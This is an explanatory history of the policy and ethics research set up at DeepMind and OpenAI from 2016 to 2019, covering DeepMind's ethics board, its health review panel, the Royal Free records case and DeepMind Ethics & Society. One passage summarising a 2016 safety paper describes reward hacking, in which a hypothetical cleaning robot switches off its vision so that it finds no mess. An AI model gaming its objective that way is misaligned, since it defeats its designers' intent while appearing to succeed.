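# How DeepMind and OpenAI built policy and ethics research teams, 2016 to 2019

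## What the two laboratories were, and what policy research meant in 2016

DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in California, are two leading artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories. Between 2016 and 2019, both hired people to study the law, politics, ethics and social effects of AI, and placed them alongside the scientists and engineers building it. Their best-known work was about the laboratories' own conduct, especially when AI researchers should withhold their findings.

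DeepMind and OpenAI were very different organisations in 2016. The main sources on their aims are their own announcements, and the main sources on their finances are the accounts and tax returns they had to file by law.

### A subsidiary and a nonprofit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The company began with old video games such as *Pong* and *Breakout*, which its programs learned to play without knowing the rules beforehand. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, and press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. The sale came with the promise of an ethics board. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one, and the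 company became famous.

In its 2016 accounts, DeepMind described its business as research in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) and technical services to other companies. According to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, DeepMind took in £40.2 million that year, all from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and spent £104.7 million on staff and related costs. Business Insider reported a loss of £164 million for the year, but this looks like a misreading, since DeepMind's next accounts listed about that sum as administrative expenses for 2016, before any income. Those expenses more than doubled in 2017, to £334 million. Because DeepMind's only customer was also its owner, it had little to bargain with, apart from its staff, if the two disagreed over the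 uses of its work.

DeepMind had also gone into medicine. In September 2015 it signed an agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), to share information and develop Streams, an app for clinicians. In April 2016 it bought another British company, Hark Health Solutions, for £1.4 million.

OpenAI was five years younger than DeepMind and had no owner. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a return (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Sutskever its research director and Brockman its chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had together committed $1 billion. Musk and Thiel had earlier invested in DeepMind.

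The founders expected to spend only a tiny part of the billion in the first few years, and they kept to that. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status listed a $10 million loan from Altman among the organization's assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016 and spent about $11 million, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. More than $7 million of this went on pay and benefits. One top researcher received over $1.9 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. DeepMind's staff costs that year were about $137 million at the exchange rate Quartz used, nearly twenty times OpenAI's.

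OpenAI's founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. In its 2016 tax return, OpenAI wrote of helping the world build safe AI and, in the next sentence, of wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It is hard to tell how much tension the founders saw between safety and openness. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founding announcement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".

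### Five terms

Technical safety research uses mathematics, algorithms and experiments to try to make AI systems themselves do what their designers intend. In its review of the year, *2017* (2017), DeepMind mentioned an "established technical safety team" that was developing ways to keep future systems dependable and under meaningful human control.

Policy research is the study of what governments, companies and other institutions should do about AI, including the rules a laboratory sets for itself. For example, OpenAI staff helped write a 2018 report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI and how others could prepare. Such work does not require changing a program's code, though it helps to know what the program can do.

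Ethics research concerns which values AI should serve, whom it may harm and who should make decisions about it, and it draws on philosophy and social science. DeepMind opened a unit for this research, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Its outside Fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. Ethics research overlaps with policy research because the question of who should make decisions about AI soon involves institutions.

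Public affairs means representing a company to governments and the press. Suleyman was doing this in September 2016, when he and researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced a joint body on AI in New York. Someone in public affairs starts from the company's position, whereas a policy researcher should be free to reach a conclusion that the company dislikes. People easily confuse the two jobs because both produce documents about regulation and the same employee may do both, and a job title is poor evidence of whether someone has a researcher's freedom.

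An oversight board is meant to review or block a company's decisions. DeepMind's health business had a panel of Independent Reviewers, who published their first annual report on its work in 2017. A board with real powers can stop a project that a research team could only argue against.

### What AI researchers had on their list

Law, ethics and economics were on the AI research agenda before these laboratories built teams for them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, gave the fullest list of topics. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They drafted the document with help from attendees of a 2015 conference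 on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures.

Russell and colleagues began their short-term priorities with economics: which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and which policies could help the people harmed. The next section, "Law and Ethics Research", included the example of self-driving cars. If these cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved, so lawyers needed to find liability rules that would still let society have the safer cars. Other questions concerned autonomous weapons, privacy, and the role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of their field. Russell and colleagues also suggested criteria for judging proposed policies, such as whether anyone can verify compliance, whether a government can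 enforce the rule, and whether it would stifle useful technology.

They turn to computer science only after that, under four headings. Verification covers whether a system meets its specification, and validity covers whether a system that meets it does what its engineers wanted. Security deals with tampering by outsiders, and control with how people can step in after a system has started to run.

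*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) followed in June 2016 with a narrower scope. It covered only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that can arise when people design an AI system badly. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, then a Google research group separate from DeepMind, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

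"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers may give it the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for speed and tidiness, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect) or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). Or the designers may know what they want but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. This problem is called scalable oversight. Even with the right objective, the robot may do harm while it learns, for instance by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket (the problem of safe exploration). It may also carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (the problem of robustness to distributional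 shift).

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left it to others. Near the end of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they posed one question for each of these neighbouring subjects, and for policy they asked how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. In a footnote that anticipated the 2018 report on malicious uses, they also distinguished security from abuse. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate AI system, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition program, while abuse concerns the use of an AI system to attack, such as a criminal training a program to hack. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the concrete problems with real cases to see what such frameworks had failed to address.

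Russell and colleagues gave several examples of existing work on professional ethics: a panel and a committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (the field's learned society), a set of robotics principles from a British research funder, and a long-term study at Stanford. None of these came from a company. OpenAI's founding announcement described the founding members other than Sutskever and Brockman as "world-class research engineers and scientists" and mentioned no position in law, economics or ethics. The new teams took up questions that academics had already written down but that few people inside the laboratories had the job of answering.

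### The Partnership on AI

Companies first tried to meet part of this need together. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind/Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, a non-profit organisation to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices, according to a press release carried by TelecomTV (*Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016). Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, presented it as a forum for open discussion and a new model of accountability. The founders said they would not use it to lobby governments for the moment, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*.

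DeepMind was thus a member from the start. The press release combined its name with Google's, but Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* listed it separately among the founding partners in a May 2017 membership list.

OpenAI joined the Partnership on AI in the first months of 2017. On 27 January, the Partnership named Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, as one of six independent members of its board, in a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). OpenAI was not yet a member. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) noted that the six board members' organisations were still completing their affiliation. When the Partnership announced twenty-two further members in May 2017, it counted OpenAI among its existing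 non-profit partners.

The make-up of that first board reflected how work was divided at the time. OpenAI sent a technical safety researcher, and the companies sent research directors and scientists. Much of the expertise in civil rights and economics came from outside the industry, with Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economic adviser. Rose told the reporter that she would leave if the Partnership turned out to be toothless. Its first programme consisted of working groups on best practices, a fellowship for people from charities, a prize for papers and a series of research challenges. None of these gave the Partnership a vote on what its members built or published. It was still active in February 2026, when it was preparing a forum on how businesses govern their use of AI.

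Inside the two laboratories, the main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and promises an ethics board |
| September 2015 | DeepMind and the Royal Free sign their first agreement to share information |
| 2016 | Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, joins OpenAI and later leads its policy work |
| July 2017 | The Independent Reviewers of DeepMind Health publish their first annual report |
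| October 2017 | DeepMind launches DeepMind Ethics & Society |
| February 2018 | OpenAI staff and outside researchers publish a report on malicious uses of AI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of the principles it means to follow |
| November 2018 | DeepMind announces that its Streams team will move to Google |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a program that writes text, and releases only a small version |
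| July 2019 | OpenAI policy researchers publish a paper on cooperation between AI developers |
| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the largest version of GPT-2 |
| December 2019 | Suleyman announces that he is leaving DeepMind for a policy role at Google |

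## DeepMind's ethics board, its talks with Google and its health review panel

DeepMind's founders wanted people outside the company to have a say over its work some years before they opened a unit to study ethics. They agreed on an ethics board when they sold the company to Google, then spent years asking Google for a different legal structure. Meanwhile, they set up a panel to review their health business. The board and the talks were secret, and outsiders know of them through journalists with unnamed sources, Suleyman, and Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which has the fullest account. The health panel is better documented, because it published two long reports and a regulator examined some of the same events.

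### The board agreed at the sale

The terms of Google's promise stayed private for five years. In March 2019, journalist Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* described them in *1843*, *The Economist*'s culture magazine. His source was a person familiar with the sale. According to a summary by the technology site 9to5Google, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind ever built.

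Sole control of AGI would have given the board enormous power, but it might never have had a chance to use it. On this description, the board had no say over game-playing programs, hospital software or anything else DeepMind was likely to make in the next few years. Its power would also have depended heavily on who could declare that a program had become AGI, since the owner of a profitable system would have had good reason to deny that it was.

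Google never published the members' names. 9to5Google reported a rumour that all three founders sat on the board, and Futurism, another technology site, said Hassabis and his original team controlled it. If so, the board was independent of Google but had little independence from DeepMind. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, said such a board should have no power beyond raising issues that software designers might overlook, according to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*.

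According to Mallaby, the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The choice of host turned out badly for DeepMind, because four months later Musk became co-chair of OpenAI, a new competitor. Earlier press reports had said only that the board had convened by January 2016. That is consistent with Mallaby's date, but it could give readers the impression that the board met regularly, and no second meeting is on record.

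### Project Mario

Mallaby dates the next attempt to 2015, when the founders began negotiating with Google for a different arrangement under the code name Project Mario. Hodson's source thought the 2014 agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but the founders presumably found it too weak or too narrow to rely on. Google was then reorganising itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet, which made a more separate DeepMind easier to imagine.

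One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If such a board decided by simple majority, either company would need two of the three independents to outvote the other. The hard part would then be deciding who chose the independents. Unlike the board of 2014, this one would have had something to govern before AGI existed.

The founders wanted DeepMind to become what they called a "global interest company". Under the plan Suleyman described in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), DeepMind would leave Alphabet and become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and is common among charities. Alphabet would remain the main funder and receive an exclusive licence to the technology. Independent trustees would oversee the directors who ran the business, and a large part of any profits would fund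 work of public benefit.

The founders argued that AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build should not belong to a single corporation, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the plans. Google's side is less well documented. Its main objection in that report was that some of the proposed structures made no financial sense for Alphabet, given what it had invested in DeepMind and was still willing to spend. The objection was serious, because under the founders' plan Alphabet would have exchanged ownership for a licence while continuing to fund DeepMind. Alphabet's shareholders could also fairly have asked why it was giving away one of its most valuable laboratories.

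The talks continued after Suleyman left DeepMind. In April 2021, according to the *Journal*, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that DeepMind would not get its separate structure. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of its work. This was close to the opposite of what the founders had asked for, because it left Google to judge how its own technology was used. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

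The founders had little to bargain with except their staff, and Google may never have meant to agree. Alternatively, its executives may have been willing at first and changed their minds as AI became more important to the business. The public evidence does not show which is true, and most of the people who have described the talks were on DeepMind's side.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

While these talks went on in private, DeepMind publicly tried outside review on a smaller scale. When it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. Suleyman chose them himself, and none had worked with him before. He wrote in the first annual report that the company needed people "to yell at us". Their elected chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who ran the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge. The others included Richard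 Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in that report. The members had signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without asking the company. They took no pay, to show their independence, and their only duty was to publish a report each year. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading.

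DeepMind (2017) described the reviewers as free to ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. They could object to a project, first to DeepMind and then to the newspapers, but they could not stop it. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, nevertheless said the arrangement was good enough for other companies to copy. He praised the panel's access, its budget and its freedom from secrecy agreements.

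The reviewers used that freedom to hire a security firm, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the data centre, the servers, the software and the way DeepMind's engineers worked. It found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the results. Huppert recalled in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept the same scrutiny, and that it declined, saying it already knew its software was secure. A second firm, Hu-Tech, studied how easy the Streams app was to use on a ward and found, among other things, that clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves.

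### The Royal Free records

The hardest issue the panel faced predated it and concerned Streams, an app that DeepMind built with the Royal Free. Streams was meant to detect acute kidney injury, which is sudden damage to the kidneys that causes few symptoms at first but raises the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The app used no AI. A standard NHS formula identified worrying test results, and Streams sent them to a clinician's phone.

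To test it, the hospital trust sent DeepMind confidential records in October and November 2015 that identified 1.6 million patients and went back five years. The National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection* (2017) noted that the agreement, dated 30 September 2015, was with Google UK Limited, not DeepMind. Acute kidney injury affects between 13 and 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital, so most of these patients had probably never had it. The Trust justified the transfer by saying that DeepMind was helping to provide direct care, but this was hard to maintain for every patient.

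*New Scientist* reported on the arrangement in April 2016, and newspapers followed. In June the campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and to the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health records. In November the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a stricter one, this time in DeepMind's own name. By February 2017 the National Data Guardian had concluded that the Royal Free had shared the records on an "inappropriate legal basis", according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

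The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the announcement of her decision, the Trust had not told patients enough about the test, and they could not reasonably have expected anyone to use their records in this way. Denham asked the Trust to do four things:

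- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any later trial
- explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients
- assess the effects on privacy
- commission an audit, which she could publish

The Information Commissioner could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 for breaching the Data Protection Act but did not. The law firm A&O Shearman explained that the Trust could keep using Streams while it fixed the problems.

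The ruling was against the hospital, not DeepMind. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why personal data is used and is responsible for that use, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Denham called the Royal Free the controller and DeepMind the processor in her letter to the Trust, which A&O Shearman quoted. The panel had already paid a lawyer, Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve, to examine the same question. He reached the same conclusion and found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached confidence.

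MedConfidential announced that the deal had broken the law, while Huppert later wrote that DeepMind had not broken it and that the ICO agreed. Both statements can be true, because a data transfer can be unlawful when the sender is the one legally at fault. The ICO announced findings about the Trust but neither blamed nor cleared DeepMind, so Huppert's statement goes slightly further than the ICO's. DeepMind's legal position as a data processor also does not settle what it should have asked before accepting the records of 1.6 million people.

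On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had misjudged the fears that a well-known technology company would arouse. Dominic King, a former surgeon, worked on DeepMind's health business. The two said they had built tools for nurses and doctors but given too little thought to being accountable to patients and the public: "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

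The case then took years to close. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in June 2018 that the Royal Free's use of Streams was lawful, though it recommended improvements. According to DeepMind (2018), one was to end a January 2016 memorandum about services the company had once planned to develop with the Trust. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) recorded that the Trust had done everything required of it and that no concerns remained about the current use of data in Streams.

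The ICO and the auditors still disagreed about the duty of confidence, which comes from judges' decisions and not from the Data Protection Act. The auditors had judged the sharing of records by whether it would trouble a clinician's conscience. The ICO thought this departed from the accepted approach, which starts from what the patient would expect, and it promised to work on clearer guidance. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later tried to sue Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out his claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024.

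### What the reviewers criticised

The panel's first report came out two days after Denham's ruling, too soon to take account of it. It was more favorable to DeepMind than the press coverage. The reviewers praised the company for publishing its hospital contracts almost in full, creating artificial patient records so that engineers could test software without real ones, and developing a log that would record every use of health data. But they held that "good enough" was not an acceptable standard for a company so close to Google. Their lawyer thought DeepMind had done too little to calm the fear that Google would combine hospital records with its own data, although the contracts forbade this and he saw no sign that anyone intended it.

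The clinical experts whom the panel had hired liked the technology but thought that DeepMind had not always grasped how hard it would be to introduce. Enthusiastic clinicians at the Royal Free had helped design Streams, but staff at another hospital might see it as one more computer system that somebody had "parachuted in". The panel also pointed out that managers could use a record of how quickly each doctor answered an alert to measure performance, and that lawyers could use it after a patient had come to harm. It said that nobody had yet worked through the consequences.

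DeepMind acted on some of this. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that work with the public had changed more than any other part of the business. The company had formed a group of more than 50 patients and carers and held a day-long meeting to draw up values. The reviewers still complained that DeepMind had no coherent plan for following up its priorities, that the group lacked ethnic and social diversity, and that paying members in shop vouchers disadvantaged the poorest.

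By their second report, the reviewers wanted to do more than react to problems, so they wrote twelve principles for any health technology company, and DeepMind agreed to be judged by them. Several went well beyond the law. Under these, a company should not take excessive profit from the public sector, should help competitors enter the market, and should let staff raise concerns without fear for their jobs.

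The panel's most serious complaint, which arose from the profit principle, was that nobody outside DeepMind knew how it planned to make money from its health business. The contracts ruled out selling data, and the reviewers had seen no sign that the company wanted to. They thought DeepMind might instead be gaining experience in Britain that it could sell abroad, building its parent's reputation, drawing hospitals towards Google's other services, or simply doing good. DeepMind said in its reply to the principles that it would charge hospitals a fair fee, linked where possible to better results for patients. In its response to the report, DeepMind (2018) added that it was still developing its longer-term business model.

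The reviewers were also uneasy about a promise on DeepMind's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud computing service. The panel thought the service was secure and saw nothing sinister in using it, but worried that ordinary readers would think the promise had already been broken. It asked DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language.

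These complaints reflected a question that had occupied the founders since 2014, which was how far DeepMind could bind its owner. The panel asked whether Alphabet could one day order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and whether a new chief executive could drop the commitments that went beyond the law. Huppert said in an interview that Suleyman had given assurances about DeepMind's independence, but that only a binding, public commitment could guarantee them if he left, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). DeepMind had been trying, and failing, to get the same kind of guarantee from Google.

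The panel itself was becoming a little less independent at the same time. The reviewers had found unpaid work hard to sustain, so they and DeepMind agreed that the company would pay them a fee of £6,157 a year. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but the company's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which was a reasonable way to give the company time to reply.

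### How the panel ended

Few of these arrangements had time to make a difference. In November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind's main laboratory kept the medical research, and the applied work became part of a new unit, Google Health. The panel ended after two and a half years because there was no DeepMind Health left to review. Huppert wrote that neither successor had adopted anything like the panel.

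The panel had warned of almost exactly this move in June but could do nothing about it. Huppert explained that DeepMind could show the reviewers its own affairs but could not tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet, because it had not asked them to sign secrecy agreements. Their freedom to repeat whatever they learned was the panel's best feature, but it also kept them from hearing about Alphabet's decisions on the future of the health business. With secrecy agreements, the reviewers might have known about the move in advance, though they could not have warned the public.

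Huppert called the results a "mixed bag". He believed the panel had improved DeepMind's conduct, particularly its clinical evidence and its work with patients, and that some of the improvement survived the move. He did not think the panel had persuaded the public to trust DeepMind, partly because it had too little time and partly because journalists, used to sanitised reports, took each published criticism as a hint of something worse. He is judging his own work, but the reports support his claim of improvement. The change in public engagement, for example, came within a year of a specific complaint.

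Soon afterwards, on 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside body of its own, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, but they had no power over products. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her statements on transgender people and immigration, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. DeepMind's health panel, by contrast, had published two reports, and DeepMind had acted on some of their recommendations.

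## How DeepMind Ethics and Society was set up and what became of it

DeepMind announced a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017, three months after the Information Commissioner's ruling on the Royal Free records. Its members' names were public, unlike those of the ethics board, and most members were DeepMind employees, unlike the reviewers of DeepMind Health. The launch is well documented, mainly in the company's announcement and one long interview with Suleyman. The unit's later history is harder to follow because DeepMind does not seem to have announced any change to it, and the evidence comes from staff biographies, job adverts and old web pages.

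### Staff and Fellows

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick co-led the unit. Harding had been head of security policy for Google in Europe and, before that, a special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister, according to *Verity Harding* (Jesus College, Cambridge). Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy, according to *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (AI Business, 2017). Both therefore came to the research unit from policy work, and Harding's job at Google was probably closer to public affairs than to research.

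The fullest report of the launch was *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Temperton, 2017), in *WIRED UK*. Temperton wrote that DeepMind had spent 18 months preparing the unit, which had about eight staff and would grow to around 25 within a year. If the 18 months are right, work began in about April 2016, when *New Scientist* first reported on the Royal Free records. In that case, the July 2017 ruling cannot have been the reason for the unit, though the earlier press coverage may have contributed. Suleyman told Temperton that the unit grew out of his seven or eight years as an activist before DeepMind, when he founded a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and advised the mayor of London.

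Six outside Fellows advised the staff. Temperton named four, Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) named a fifth, James Manyika, and Gizmodo Australia named the sixth, Edward Felten.

| Fellow | Field | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, risks from advanced AI | Director of the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
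| Diane Coyle | Economics | Professor at the University of Manchester |
| Edward Felten | Computer science | Professor at Princeton University |
| Christiana Figueres | Diplomacy and climate change | Convener of Mission 2020, a climate campaign |
| James Manyika | Economics of technology | Chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm |
| Jeffrey Sachs | Economics | Professor at Columbia University |

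The Fellows took no pay and signed no secrecy agreements. "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere," Coyle told Temperton. She said her role was to review research, join workshops and give feedback. The reviewers of DeepMind Health had the same freedom to speak, but they also had a budget and a duty to report. DeepMind announced no such duty for the Fellows, and no budget for finding out what was happening inside the company.

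### Aims, principles and themes

Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. They started from the premise that all uses of AI should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, and said research was needed to find out what that meant in practice.

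They had also drawn up five principles with the Fellows, other academics and civil society groups. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* listed them briefly, and Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit* paraphrased them at more length:

- **Social benefit.** AI should serve the global social and environmental good.
- **Rigorous and evidence-based.** The unit would open its research to peer review and criticism.
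- **Transparent and open.** It would say whom it worked with, attach no conditions to its grants and make no attempt to influence the results.
- **Diverse and interdisciplinary.** It would draw on many disciplines and points of view.
- **Collaborative and inclusive.** It would support public debate as well as academic debate.

Legassick and Harding offered the five principles as a guarantee of the quality and openness of the unit's own work, and four of them are about how to do research. Gizmodo Australia probably misread them when it took them as rules for DeepMind's scientists and developers. Only the first principle concerns the technology itself, and it is so broad that it would be hard to show that any project had broken it. The promise of openness was also limited. According to Temperton, DeepMind would always disclose that it had funded a piece of research but might keep the amount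 secret.

The unit's research had six themes:

1. privacy, transparency and fairness
2. economic impacts
3. governance and accountability
4. managing AI risk
5. AI morality and values
6. how AI can address the world's challenges

The unit planned to study algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons, among other things. Legassick and Harding cited existing work they admired, such as the journalist Julia Angwin's study of racism in the algorithms that American courts use. Many of the unit's topics had already appeared in the research priorities of Russell and colleagues.

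Two of the themes overlap with technical safety research. "Managing AI risk" can include accidents like those that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot. A safety researcher tries to train the robot not to knock over a vase, while an ethics researcher might ask how reliable the robot must be before anyone is allowed to sell it, and who should pay for any damage.

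The work of Ethics & Society and DeepMind's safety team overlapped more closely in "AI morality and values". The safety team worked on what it called specification, or defining what a system is supposed to do. Engineers can't specify the right behaviour until somebody has decided what it is, and people disagree about that. This makes it hard to separate the philosophical question of whose values a system should follow from the engineering question of how to make it follow them. DeepMind nevertheless described the two groups separately. Its later web page *We want AI to benefit the world* describes technical safety as "a core element of our research" and covers Ethics & Society, with its own staff of ethicists and policy researchers, under a separate heading.

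### What it could make DeepMind do

There is no evidence that DeepMind Ethics & Society had the right to review, delay or stop a DeepMind project. In the launch announcement, Legassick and Harding did not mention such a right or any duty for other teams to consult the unit. Its researchers would work in parallel with the staff who built DeepMind's products but would not help build them, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017). According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, there was no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

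Suleyman told Temperton that DeepMind needed anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in bias and autonomous weapons on its own staff to give feedback and guidance to its researchers and software developers. He thought that sending an engineer a paper by an outsider would not have the same effect. Temperton suggested that the unit might spot and expose problems like those at the Royal Free.

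This is a reasonable case for putting ethics researchers inside a company. A colleague can hear about a project while it is still easy to change, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind Health started after newspapers had already reported the problem. But the developers were free to ignore their colleague's advice. Gizmodo Australia raised the hard case in which the unit advises against a use of AI that Google expects to be profitable. DeepMind did not explain in anything it published at the launch what would happen then.

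No outsider had the job of checking DeepMind Ethics and Society. Science Trends reported that a panel of reviewers would check the unit's conclusions, but that panel belonged to DeepMind Health and was not responsible for the unit.

### The reception

Many reporters began by noting that the unit was not the promised ethics board, whose members were still unknown to outsiders. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, whose article Silicon Republic summarised, said DeepMind should publish the members' names or at least explain why it would not. She also asked how a company that meant to profit from AI could fund impartial research on AI ethics.

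Suleyman answered that the two bodies had different jobs. The ethics board dealt with AGI, on a timescale of ten to thirty years, while the new unit would study systems that were already in use or soon would be. He said the board had some outside members and had been "reasonably successful", but did not say what it had achieved. His answer explained why DeepMind might want both bodies but did not address Lomas's point about the names. It also identified no reviewer for DeepMind's current projects outside the health business, and none was publicly known.

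The other complaint was about timing, since the launch followed a controversy over health data. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) linked the two in its headline, and TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) predicted that the announcement would help repair the company's image. Suleyman cited the independent reviewers as proof that DeepMind had taken serious steps to be open about its work with the NHS. He also conceded that he might look back in a year and see faults in the new unit, as he had with the health reviewers.

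Another worry was that a rich company would hire the experts who might otherwise have criticised it. Coyle thought this was largely unfounded. She told Temperton that universities reward people for staying within one discipline, so interdisciplinary research is hard to start there. Bostrom welcomed the unit as one voice among many and said he would be concerned if it were the only one. Both were Fellows, so they were hardly neutral, although neither was paid. The worry is difficult to test because nobody can say what the people DeepMind hired would have written elsewhere.

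### Growth, departures and a change of name

DeepMind does not appear to have published a later headcount, so it is unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 people. The unit did hire researchers, and *AI for everyone*, an episode of DeepMind's podcast, featured Harding as its co-lead along with two research scientists, William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa. The episode notes recommend an exhibition that was due to close in October 2020, so Harding was probably still co-lead in 2019 or 2020. It is unclear when Legassick left.

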